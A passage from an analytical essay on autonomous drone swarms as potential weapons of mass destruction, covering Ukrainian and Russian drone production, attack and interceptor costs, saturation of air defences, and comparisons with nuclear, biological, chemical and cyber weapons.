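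The calculation, in a footnote, contains a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a drone the size of a large beetle fits in a box measuring 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, but give the volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. They therefore calculate that 10 billion drones would take up 160,000 cubic metres and fit easily in their example hangar, which has a volume of about 260,000 cubic metres. The correct total is 320,000 cubic metres, which is too large for the hangar.

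But one drone for each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would take up 262,000 cubic metres. The claim is therefore only just true, since that many drones would about fill the hangar if they were packed to the roof without gaps.

It is also much less informative than it sounds, because the size of the hangar doesn't show how many factories, parts and workers it would take to fill it. If a packed FPV drone of the kind used in Ukraine takes up a box of 40 × 40 × 15 centimetres, the same hangar would hold nearly 11 million of them, close to the highest claim for Ukraine's annual production. Ukraine needed a wartime industry to reach that level. At 10 million drones a year, making one for every person alive would take 820 years.

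MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that they are imagining a much larger industry, since they think AI and robots could eventually double industrial output every few years or even months. Ukraine's drone output has itself roughly doubled each year since 2023. Going from 10 million drones a year to 8.2 billion would take almost ten more doublings. If industry does grow that fast, making the drones might be feasible, but that would depend on the industrial growth and not on whether the drones fit in a hangar. The volume also doesn't support the word "secretively", because a hangar could hide the finished drones but not necessarily the industry that made them.

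Shrinking a drone to save space also tends to shorten its range, because a drone half as long in every direction has only an eighth of the volume and much less room for a battery. Somebody would then have to move billions of these short-range drones from a hangar to places near billions of people around the world, which a calculation of volume doesn't account for.

### The sceptics on production and cost

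Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will soon be able to kill on the largest scale. Their threshold is high: at least one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They accept that swarms could inflict mass casualties on cities, but think nobody is likely to build enough weapons to pass that threshold in the near future, partly because states that want to kill on that scale have other means.

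Maas and colleagues start from a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of Russell's allies. If small drones cost $100 each and half of them succeed, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, at a cost of $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to allow for delivery. Maas and colleagues compare this with the cost of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads $48.5 million, while estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. They conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but "not dramatically so".

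This comparison is fair for a state that already has nuclear weapons and is deciding what to buy next, but for anyone else it leaves out the largest expense. In the cost model, c is the price of one more bomb, and F includes the reactors or enrichment plants, the scientists and the tests. A state without a nuclear programme cannot buy a B61 for $4.9 million. Maas and colleagues recognise part of this when they say that swarms might seem more achievable because they depend less on controlled materials.

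Aguirre's price of $100 is also uncertain. Russell told the Lords committee that autonomous weapons could cost as little as a landmine, about £6, which would cut the cost of the same attack to roughly $3 million. Real prices are higher so far. Ukraine's FPV drones cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, and most need a pilot. At $400 each, Aguirre's attack would cost $160 million. Choussat's forecast of thousands of dollars is for a more capable drone that can find people inside buildings. At $3,000 each, the attack would cost $1.2 billion. The estimates therefore range from a few million dollars, which a rich individual could pay, to more than $1 billion, which only states and very large organisations could spend on one attack.

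The objection that enough weapons would be hard to procure is much weaker now. As evidence for it, Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone was to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Just Security puts production in 2022 at 3,000 to 5,000, so output rose at least 600-fold in three years.

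The comparison is inexact because forecasts of the time were about larger and far more expensive aircraft than an FPV drone. That also limits their use as a guide to mass attacks, which would rely on the cheapest drones that work. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that determined states might increase production, and that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become feasible if the civilian drone industry switched to making weapons. That industry sold about five million consumer drones in 2020, and Ukraine has since built a military drone industry of about the same size.

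Estimates of Ukraine's current drone production vary. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives totals of 800,000 drones for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and at least 4 million for 2025, and a government plan of 7 million for 2026. In July 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts quoted by TechRadar expect 5 or 6 million for 2026. Part of the gap may come from confusing production capacity with actual output. For example, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year.

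Figures for Russia are even less certain. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to the Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. A Ukrainian General Staff statement carried by RBC-Ukraine put this at 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. Yet TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments that put Russia's entire drone output at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. The United States makes far fewer, about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by Euromaidan Press.

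Even the low estimates undercut the claim that production is the main barrier for a state at war. On Aguirre's assumptions, a million casualties would take two million drones, which Ukraine could make in about five months at 5 million a year. If only one drone in ten succeeded, it would take 10 million, or two years of output. Either way, the state would have to stockpile the drones, which Ukraine cannot do now because its army uses them faster than factories can supply them. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500.

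Such a state could also afford the attack. If delivery doubles the cost of each drone, two million drones at $400 each would cost $1.6 billion. At $3,000 each, the total would be $12 billion, which is a heavy burden but still less than the roughly $18.5 billion that OSW reports Ukraine set aside in 2025 for drones made at home. Maas and colleagues mention a suggestion by the researcher Alexey Turchin that the price would have to fall below $1 for swarms to threaten a global catastrophe. That seems much too strict for a threshold of a million deaths.

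These calculations assume that factories could make autonomous weapons as easily as piloted ones, which nobody has shown yet. Nearly all the drones in the production figures need a pilot, or at least a person to pick the target. Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024 and used a similar number of Hornets in mid-2026, far fewer than the millions in the production figures. Adding a better camera and a computer also raises the price and uses parts that may be harder to get in bulk. An attack on a city would probably cause fewer casualties than calculated, because people take shelter and defenders shoot back.

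The production objection applies much more strongly to armed groups. The figures come from states that spend billions of dollars and can run factories openly. Russell himself doubts that the Islamic State could have set up a factory making millions of autonomous weapons. The group converted civilian drones to carry explosives, but few enough for people to fly. Without its own factories, such a group could mount Russell's kind of attack only by buying or stealing weapons that someone else had already mass-produced.

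## Defence against swarms and the contest of costs

In the cost model, a defence works by lowering p, the chance that one weapon destroys its target. If it stops nine drones out of ten, the attacker needs ten times as many to do the same damage. But the defender pays for every shot and can fire only so many at once, and a large, cheap attack exploits both limits.

Most of the evidence on costs comes from the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they are not autonomous weapons. They show how defences cope with large numbers of cheap weapons, but not how defences would cope with weapons that search for targets.

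### What each defence acts on

A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It can also broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that lead the drone off course. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* counts this second method, called spoofing, among the relatively cheap defences. Autonomy weakens jamming more than it weakens any other defence, because a drone that makes all its decisions on board needs no link to a pilot.

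Guns are also cheap to fire, but they can need a lot of people to operate them. Ukraine's mobile teams, which drove heavy machine guns and searchlights into the path of incoming drones, used about 50,000 personnel, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* by RUSI, a London defence institute. Russia responded by flying its drones as high as 13,000 feet, above the guns' reach. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) appears to have used the cannon on its Apache helicopters against drones, judging by a video that The Aviationist (2026) analysed. An analyst told The National's *Apache, Merlin, Wildcats* (2026) that Shaheds were "sitting ducks" for helicopters because most cannot take evasive action. Drones that could detect and dodge a helicopter would be harder to hit. Automatic guns like those on warships could replace some of the gun crews.

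Missiles home in on the drone itself, usually by radar or heat, so removing the pilot does not protect it. But missiles are expensive. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* puts the cost of a Patriot missile at about $4 million. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* mentions American fighters firing $500,000 missiles at drones. The Coyote, a small American interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot, according to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* Guided rockets cost $20,000 to $30,000, but flying the jet that fires them adds considerable expense, according to NE Herald's *$20,000 Iranian drones are testing $4 million US Patriots*.

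Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Ukraine's typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials reported success rates above 60% and more than 100,000 interceptors built in 2025, according to CSIS. Autonomy helps the defender here because onboard software steers the interceptor in the final stage, so the operator needs much less skill, as Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains. By June 2026, interceptors were stopping about half of the Shahed-type drones Russia launched, up from about 10% during the winter, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones* (2026).

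Russia responded with a faster drone, the jet-powered Geran-4. If an interceptor can reach anything within 10 kilometres of its launch site, a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 185 kilometres an hour takes about six and a half minutes to fly straight across that zone. A Geran-4 flying at 500 kilometres an hour takes less than two and a half minutes, and the defender has to detect it, identify it and launch within that time.

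A laser burns through one drone at a time. If it needs five seconds per drone and the drones are in range for a minute, it can destroy at most 12. A high-power microwave weapon can disrupt the electronics of every drone in its beam. Both weapons work on drones that ignore radio signals. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called microwaves "the technology most capable of defeating swarms and high-volume attacks". Stacie Pettyjohn, who co-wrote the report, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon should use improved gun ammunition against small swarms and microwaves against large ones. The electricity for a shot costs little, but the equipment is expensive and has too short a combat record for a reliable cost per kill.

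Nets and hardened buildings block the path of both piloted and autonomous drones. Ukraine has hung miles of netting over roads. The cost depends on the length of road or the number of windows to be protected, not on how many drones attack, so cost per kill is of little use as a measure. Choussat objects that a few drones with breaching charges could open a hole for the rest, or that an attacker could release drones underneath the net.

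### Saturation

Suppose a base has 80 single-use interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting its target. Against 100 drones, it shoots down 72 on average and 28 get through. Against 200, it still shoots down only 72, so 128 get through, more than four times as many.

| Attacking drones | Shot down | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (two shots at each) | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 100 | 72 | 28 |
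| 200 | 72 | 128 |

An attacker that sends 80 drones loses nine for every one that gets through. The defence then has no shots left, so every additional drone gets through.

Timing matters as much as the number of drones. If the same 200 drones came in five waves of 40 and the base could reload between waves, only two would get through in total. Because autonomous weapons can all arrive together, autonomy's main military advantage may be that it lets an attacker saturate defences that could handle the same drones in smaller groups.

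Even a few drones that get through can damage an air defence system. RUSI reports that the first Patriot system Ukraine lost faced 75 Geran drones in succession. The defenders shot down 73 of them, but the system was still damaged.

Air defences are also more likely to make mistakes when the sky is crowded. By CSIS's count, Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March 2026, mostly at Gulf states, after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader. Daily launches then fell to between 190 and 392. In the first week, Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

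Drones can saturate a defence over months as well as minutes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives the example of a country that makes 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of a kill, while its enemy launches 5,000 drones a month. Once the country's missile stocks run out, it stops 950 drones a month and the other 4,050 get through.

### The cost-exchange ratio

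The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. If a $4 million Patriot missile destroys a $35,000 Shahed, the ratio is about 114. This comparison, which journalists and analysts quoted widely during the war in the Gulf, exaggerates what defenders spent.

Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* reports a better estimate by Kelly Grieco, an airpower expert at the Stimson Center, for the first weekend of the war. Iran had fired 541 drones at the UAE, which said it had intercepted 506. Grieco put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and estimated that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. That implies the UAE spent roughly $400,000 to $1.5 million on each drone it shot down, so it cannot have used a Patriot on every one.

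Cheaper weapons can reverse the ratio. The table below counts only ammunition and assumes every missile and rocket hits. For interceptor drones, it uses a price of $3,000 and a success rate of 60%, which gives a cost of $5,000 per kill. The last column shows how the same defences would fare against a small FPV drone.

| Defence | Cost per kill | Spent per $1 of a $35,000 Shahed | Spent per $1 of a $400 FPV drone |
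|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $114 | $10,000 |
| Fighter's air-to-air missile | $500,000 | $14 | $1,250 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.60 | $313 |
| Guided rocket | $25,000 | $0.71 | $63 |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | $0.14 | $12.50 |

Shooting down a Shahed with interceptor drones costs far less than the Shahed, but shooting down a small FPV drone that way costs over ten times as much as the FPV drone. Cheap interceptors have therefore solved the cost problem only for large, slow drones. Against a swarm of very small drones, the defender would need a cheaper defence, such as guns or microwaves.

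The ratio also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it prevents $10 million of damage. And a rich country can afford a bad ratio for a long time, as long as it can buy more missiles.

In 2026 the supply of interceptor missiles was often a tighter limit than cost. *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, a CSIS analysis by Park, reports that the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot missiles left by July. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and the larger THAAD system against ballistic missiles, so each Patriot fired at a drone leaves one fewer for that purpose.

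Russia's jet drones show how quickly the ratio of defence costs to attack costs can change. They cost several times as much as the older models, Meduza reports, so Russia gave up part of its price advantage. But most of Ukraine's cheap interceptors could not catch them. In October, stopping one cost between $2,000 and $4 million depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. If a fighter uses a $500,000 missile to destroy a $140,000 jet drone, Ukraine spends about $3.60 for each dollar Russia spends. When Ukraine used an interceptor drone against the slower Shahed, it spent 14 cents for each Russian dollar.

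By early December, Ukraine was shooting down about 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, up from 55% in September, its commander-in-chief said. F-16s made 40% of the jet drone kills, and missiles for the F-16s were in short supply, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

Despite that improvement, the number of drones getting through fell only modestly, because Russia launched more. In September, it sent 2,730 jet drones, and roughly 300 a week escaped interception. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 still escaped during one week in late November, which implies about 1,100 launches that week.

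### Why growth can help the attacker first and the defender later

If both sides keep buying more weapons, it is not obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this by holding the ratio of the two sides' investments fixed and working out how well an attack does as both investments grow. In some kinds of conflict, growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

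A partial defence is like a wall along half a border, which gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall because the attacker goes around it. While both sides are poor, the attacker can concentrate on the gaps. Once the defender can afford to cover everything, further spending by the attacker achieves little.

One of their models illustrates this with a computer system that has 10 unknown flaws. Attacker and defender each search for them at random with equal effort, and the attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender does not. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker has 1.6 usable ones on average. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if both find all ten.

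Missile defence seems to work differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this formula for the expected number of hits on a target:

Hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an attacker and a defender fire the same number of missiles, each defending missile has a 90% chance of stopping the one it aims at, and every missile that gets past hits its target. Ten attacking missiles then score one hit on average, and 1,000 score 100. The defence stops the same share of missiles in both cases, but the number of hits grows with the size of the attack. To prevent this, the defender would need a wall of missiles with no gaps, and so many missiles would get in each other's way.

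A defending drone swarm might be able to form such a wall, because its drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a later defensive phase for swarms "plausible but far from certain", and simulations since then have not settled the matter. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen (2026) modelled interceptor swarms against intruders that dodge. Defenders stopped every intruder 96.8% of the time when they planned for an opponent that reacts to them, and 94.6% with simpler tactics.

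*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) is less encouraging for the defender. In its simulated battles, the defence needed about two drones for every "effective" attacker, a count that adjusts for the quality of each side's weapons. By that formula, the number of defenders needed grows in proportion to the attack, so proportional growth on both sides favours neither. Range mattered more, because when the defenders' weapons had too short a reach, the attacking swarm became in effect 10 to 100 times larger.

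### Which phase drone warfare is in

How well defence works seems to depend on the type of drone. Against slow Shaheds, Ukraine looks close to the defensive phase. It has spread sensors and interceptors over a large country, and its commander-in-chief says it stops 95 to 100% of these drones, depending on the weather. Jet drones have made defence harder again. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked launches and interceptions week by week and found that Ukraine gained the upper hand in spring, then intercepted a smaller share from June as Russia introduced the faster models. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July.

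Small drones at the front still favour the attacker. Choussat says 75% of some types never reach their targets, yet drones cause 80% of the war's casualties. The attacker can afford these losses because each drone costs little.

However, these swings are weak evidence for Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Their result applies when both sides buy more of the same weapons, whereas Ukraine's defence improved with a new kind of interceptor and then lost some of that gain when drones with a new engine appeared. Defenders who have covered every gap against one type of drone may have to start again when the next appears. Both sides are also still expanding their arsenals. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that, according to President Zelensky, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

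Most other countries would probably face an autonomous swarm attack in the early phase, when growth helps the attacker, because few have anything like Ukraine's network of sensors and cheap interceptors. Even the United States lacks enough of them, according to the CNAS report.

### Can a defender cover a city?

Choussat argues that cities are almost impossible to defend against small autonomous drones. People in the streets are exposed, but buildings block the defenders' view and line of fire, and a missed shot may hit a home. Walls also weaken the pulse from a microwave or similar weapon. Radar cannot easily distinguish small drones near the ground from birds and clutter. In Choussat's scenario, drones that find no victim wait in a corner for days, so the defender would have to search the whole city for them after the attack.

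In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn gives reasons why autonomy might favour defenders. Defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper because they do not need to move and can be designed for ground the defender already knows. A state could therefore deploy more of them than an attacker could send. Defenders can also alter the surroundings to confuse the attacker's software, much as stickers on a stop sign have fooled self-driving cars. Kallenborn does not claim that these advantages are decisive, and notes that swarms may also overwhelm air defences.

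The two arguments apply to different targets. An air base is small, its owner can clear the ground around it, and attackers have to come to it. A city is far larger, and fixed weapons protect only the area around them. Suppose an automatic post can defend everything within 500 metres. A city of 800 square kilometres, roughly the size of Kyiv, would need about 1,000 posts even if the areas they covered did not overlap. With 80 interceptors per post at $3,000 each, the ammunition would cost $240 million. An attacker could send 1,000 drones, also at $3,000 each, into a single district for $3 million. The drones would face the 80 interceptors of one post and whatever neighbouring posts could add.

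A government could afford $240 million for its capital, but it would have to repeat the purchase in every city it wanted to protect, while the attacker needs to choose only one. Mobile interceptors could fly to the district under attack, so the defender would need fewer posts but would lose the saving that Kallenborn expects from stationary weapons. RUSI describes the same problem on a larger scale. Cheap interceptors have a short range, so an enemy can bypass a strong position, and covering the entire front would take thousands of them. Ukraine copes by thinning out each attack as it crosses hundreds of kilometres, but the Baltic states may not have the room to do this.

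The defender's best chance is probably before the drones spread out. Small drones have short ranges, so Choussat expects a larger aircraft or a missile to carry them to the city, hundreds to tens of thousands at a time. A carrier with 1,000 drones worth $3,000 each is a $3 million target, not counting the carrier itself, so a $4 million Patriot missile would be a reasonable way to stop it. But Choussat also describes drones hidden in a shipping container and launched from a nearby port. Air defences could not stop those before launch, so the defender would have to find the container first.

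## Autonomous weapons beside other candidate superweapons

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are classed as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which have separate treaties and government agencies. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, makes the most detailed case for including a swarm that could kill tens of thousands of people in a city. The case has serious gaps, although a weapon can be as deadly as a WMD without being classed as one.

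### The definition of 1948

The United Nations has had a definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) since 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to say which weapons were outside its remit. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the commission listed atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. The UN General Assembly still used this definition in a 2017 resolution on preventing new types of WMD.

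Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed to the same commission a definition that listed no specific weapons. Time magazine reported that the definition would have covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". A large enough swarm of autonomous weapons would meet it.

The commission's wording is harder to apply because the weapons on its list differ so much. Kallenborn points out that an assassin used the toxin ricin to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If a new weapon only had to match that, a handgun would count as a WMD. If it had to match the atomic bomb, it would have to kill far more people. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000, according to Maas and colleagues. At Aguirre's success rate of one drone in two, a swarm would need 280,000 drones to kill as many.

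### Kallenborn's argument

Seth Carus reviewed the history of the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) and found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Instead of choosing one, Kallenborn asks why governments treat these weapons differently from others, and finds three reasons. They can do enormous harm, they kill civilians along with soldiers, and they work in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation. Kallenborn then considers whether the same reasons apply to armed swarms that move and choose targets without human help.

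Such a swarm can meet the harm criterion because its owner can keep adding drones. In one example, 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would exceed almost any threshold. Kallenborn, in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, uses a lower baseline of 1,000 drones, each carrying about as much explosive as a hand grenade, but accepts that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point cites Intel's light shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. These shows demonstrate that thousands of drones can fly in the same airspace, but not that they can find targets together, because light-show drones usually follow preplanned routes.

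The argument about civilians depends on the one about scale, because a very large swarm has to choose its own targets. Kallenborn doubts that software can choose them well. The software might mistake a rake for a rifle. Even if it recognises a rifle, the person holding it could be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Weapons that move are harder to keep away from civilians. An automatic gun on Antarctic sea ice threatens almost nobody, but if it had wheels it could reach a research station.

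A swarm could also spread mistakes. If one drone takes a convoy of civilian vehicles for army trucks, it may pass the error on to all the others.

Swarms fail the remaining test because they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets. Defending against them doesn't require vaccines or radiation detectors, and they leave nothing like fallout. Kallenborn still concludes that great harm and an inability to spare civilians are enough to make them WMD.

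### Problems with both premises

Other weapons also kill more people when there are more of them. Nearly every weapon would count as a WMD if the only test were whether enough copies of it could kill a given number of people. In one night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiary bombs. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. Arms-control treaties do not classify incendiary bombs or machetes as WMD.

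Russell argues that an autonomous attack needs only a few willing people. The raid on Tokyo took about 3,000 airmen, and the genocide in Rwanda took many thousands of killers. This difference would fix this part of the argument, but the number of people who must agree to an attack is a separate criterion that is not in the 1948 definition.

The article for the Modern War Institute calls these swarms "inherently" unable to tell civilians from soldiers, while the full study says only that they will be unable to in the near term. The study's claim is easier to defend, but it makes the classification temporary. A software update could make a swarm better at recognising people, but it couldn't stop fallout from drifting or a contagious disease from spreading.

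Machines' visual recognition has improved faster than some critics expected. Kallenborn quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said in 2012 that machines might gain limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Little more than a decade later, drones in Ukraine could label vehicles and people. Judging whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight is much harder, and no developer has shown that a drone can do it reliably in battle.

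Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks machines could eventually make fewer such mistakes than people. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it is expendable, it can wait for certainty before firing. Kallenborn answers that lacking emotion helps only if the machine's judgement is nearly as good as a person's, and that armies will not want to lose valuable robots by making them wait. His second point seems weak for drones that cost a few hundred dollars and fly only once.

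How many civilians a swarm kills also depends on where its owner sends it. Kallenborn accepts that it is easier to avoid harming civilians at sea, where warships look quite different from most civilian vessels and have little to hide behind, or in an area with no civilians. The harm artillery does to civilians likewise depends on where it is aimed. Governments class unguided rockets as conventional weapons, even though a large battery of them aimed at a town meets both of the study's main conditions. A larger battery does more harm, and the rockets hit civilians and soldiers alike.

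### The fear of selective killing

Some opponents of autonomous weapons fear them because they could kill selectively. The open letter of July 2015 listed "selectively killing a particular ethnic group" among the tasks for which autonomous weapons would be ideal. The drones in *Slaughterbots* identify their victims by face. Kallenborn warns that a government might use swarms for genocide, because software may be able to detect visible signs of ethnicity.

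This doesn't quite contradict the claim that swarms cannot discriminate, though the two are in tension. Using a weapon lawfully in war requires identifying whether a person is taking part in the fighting, which depends on context. Someone planning a massacre may need only a rough guess based on a person's appearance, so software that is too inaccurate for lawful use could still be accurate enough for persecution.

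Selectivity could also make mass killing more tempting. A government that wanted to kill one ethnic group in a mixed city could not use a nuclear bomb without also killing its own supporters and destroying the buildings, but a selective swarm might spare both. A definition of WMD that covered only indiscriminate weapons would exclude such swarms, even though their selectivity would make them more useful to that government.

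### How far the term already stretches

Under American law, a weapon can count as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) even if it cannot cause mass casualties. Del Terzo and Dunne (2025), in *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, count at least four definitions of WMD in federal statutes. Some require a weapon that can kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", without giving a number. The definition in the criminal code has no minimum number of casualties and covers bombs and grenades, so a single drone carrying a grenade would probably qualify. Prosecutors used this definition against Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and against people with pipe bombs.

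In December 2025, President Trump issued an order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, although drug dealers generally do not intend to kill their customers. Del Terzo and Dunne explain that the order cannot change the definitions Congress has enacted.

Kallenborn defends calling swarms WMD for practical reasons. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty ban WMD from orbit and the ocean floor without defining them, so both would apply to swarms if swarms counted as WMD. The United States, Russia and China have also joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none of them has joined the treaty against landmines. The WMD label might therefore help persuade the great powers to accept limits on swarms. But the nuclear treaty lets these three countries keep their own bombs, which probably did more to persuade them to join than the label did.

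Critics of the term "WMD" say it helped win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because it made people think of nuclear bombs when the accusation was about chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn responds by citing a 2012 Washington Post poll on Syria. Only 17% of Americans favoured military intervention, but 63% said they would support it if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. The question named chemical weapons, so respondents were not confusing them with nuclear ones. However, the poll can't show whether people would fear chemical weapons so much if governments had not grouped them with nuclear weapons for decades.

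### Who counts swarms among new superweapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse name four destructive technologies that fast AI progress could bring: new biological weapons, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing. Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also the other weapons on the list. Living cells are evidence that something like it is possible, since they assemble proteins one small molecule at a time.

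Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons* discusses autonomous drones alongside mirror life. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but natural life uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them.

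Others worry more about AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. It also recommends keeping weaponisable AI away from "rogue actors".

Mitre's testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), puts "wonder weapons" first among the five. Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, asked senators to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million top programmers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the warning that a "decisive wonder weapon" could appear suddenly and give a large advantage to whoever had it first. Cyber weapons fit that description better than drone swarms do. Software can be copied a million times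 in a day, whereas drones have to be built in factories, and armies have been adapting to them for years as they improved.

These four works are weaker evidence than works by four separate groups of weapons experts would be. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Choussat works. All four works are also about dangers from AI, so they naturally cover weapons that AI would change.

### Six kinds of weapon compared

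In the table, a dagger (†) marks a speculative entry, meaning that neither past use nor a detailed calculation gives it much support.

| | Autonomous swarms | Nuclear | Biological, including mirror life | Chemical | Cyber | Atomically precise manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible harm | About a million deaths† | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Most of humanity† | Tens of thousands of deaths | Thousands of deaths, indirectly† | Unknown, perhaps most of humanity† |
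| Main barrier to acquisition | Mass production | Nuclear material | Expertise; for mirror life, unsolved science | Large quantities | Skill | Nobody has invented it |
| Controllability | Medium† | High until launch | Very low if contagious | Depends on the weather | Medium | Unknown† |
| Detectability of preparation | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Very low | Unknown† |
| Available defence | Many kinds, all with gaps | Very little | Slow; for mirror life, little† | Good for soldiers, poor for civilians | Good but uneven | Unknown† |
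| Maturity in 2026 | A few reported attacks | Mature | Older agents mature; mirror life unbuilt | Mature | In daily use | An idea |

A biological weapon could do the most harm because a contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads after its release. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered disease could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. No one has released such a disease, so this is speculation.

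The nuclear figure is better supported. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide. Arsenals are much smaller now, but cities are larger, and smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and ruin harvests. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic "nuclear winter" unlikely with today's arsenals, but some climate scientists disagree.

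Neither chemical weapons nor drones multiply after release. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths. To kill a million people with drone swarms, a state would need an industry like Ukraine's and years of stockpiling, and defenders would have to stop few of the drones. A swarm could kill more people indirectly by damaging a nuclear power station or a chemical plant. But Maas and colleagues doubt that attacks on infrastructure would kill a million people, and point out that such attacks do not seem to require autonomous weapons.

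Cyber weapons would kill mostly by cutting off power, water or hospital care. Few deaths so far have a clear link to a cyberattack, so the estimate of "thousands" of deaths is a guess. The harm from atomically precise manufacturing would depend on what its owner made with it.

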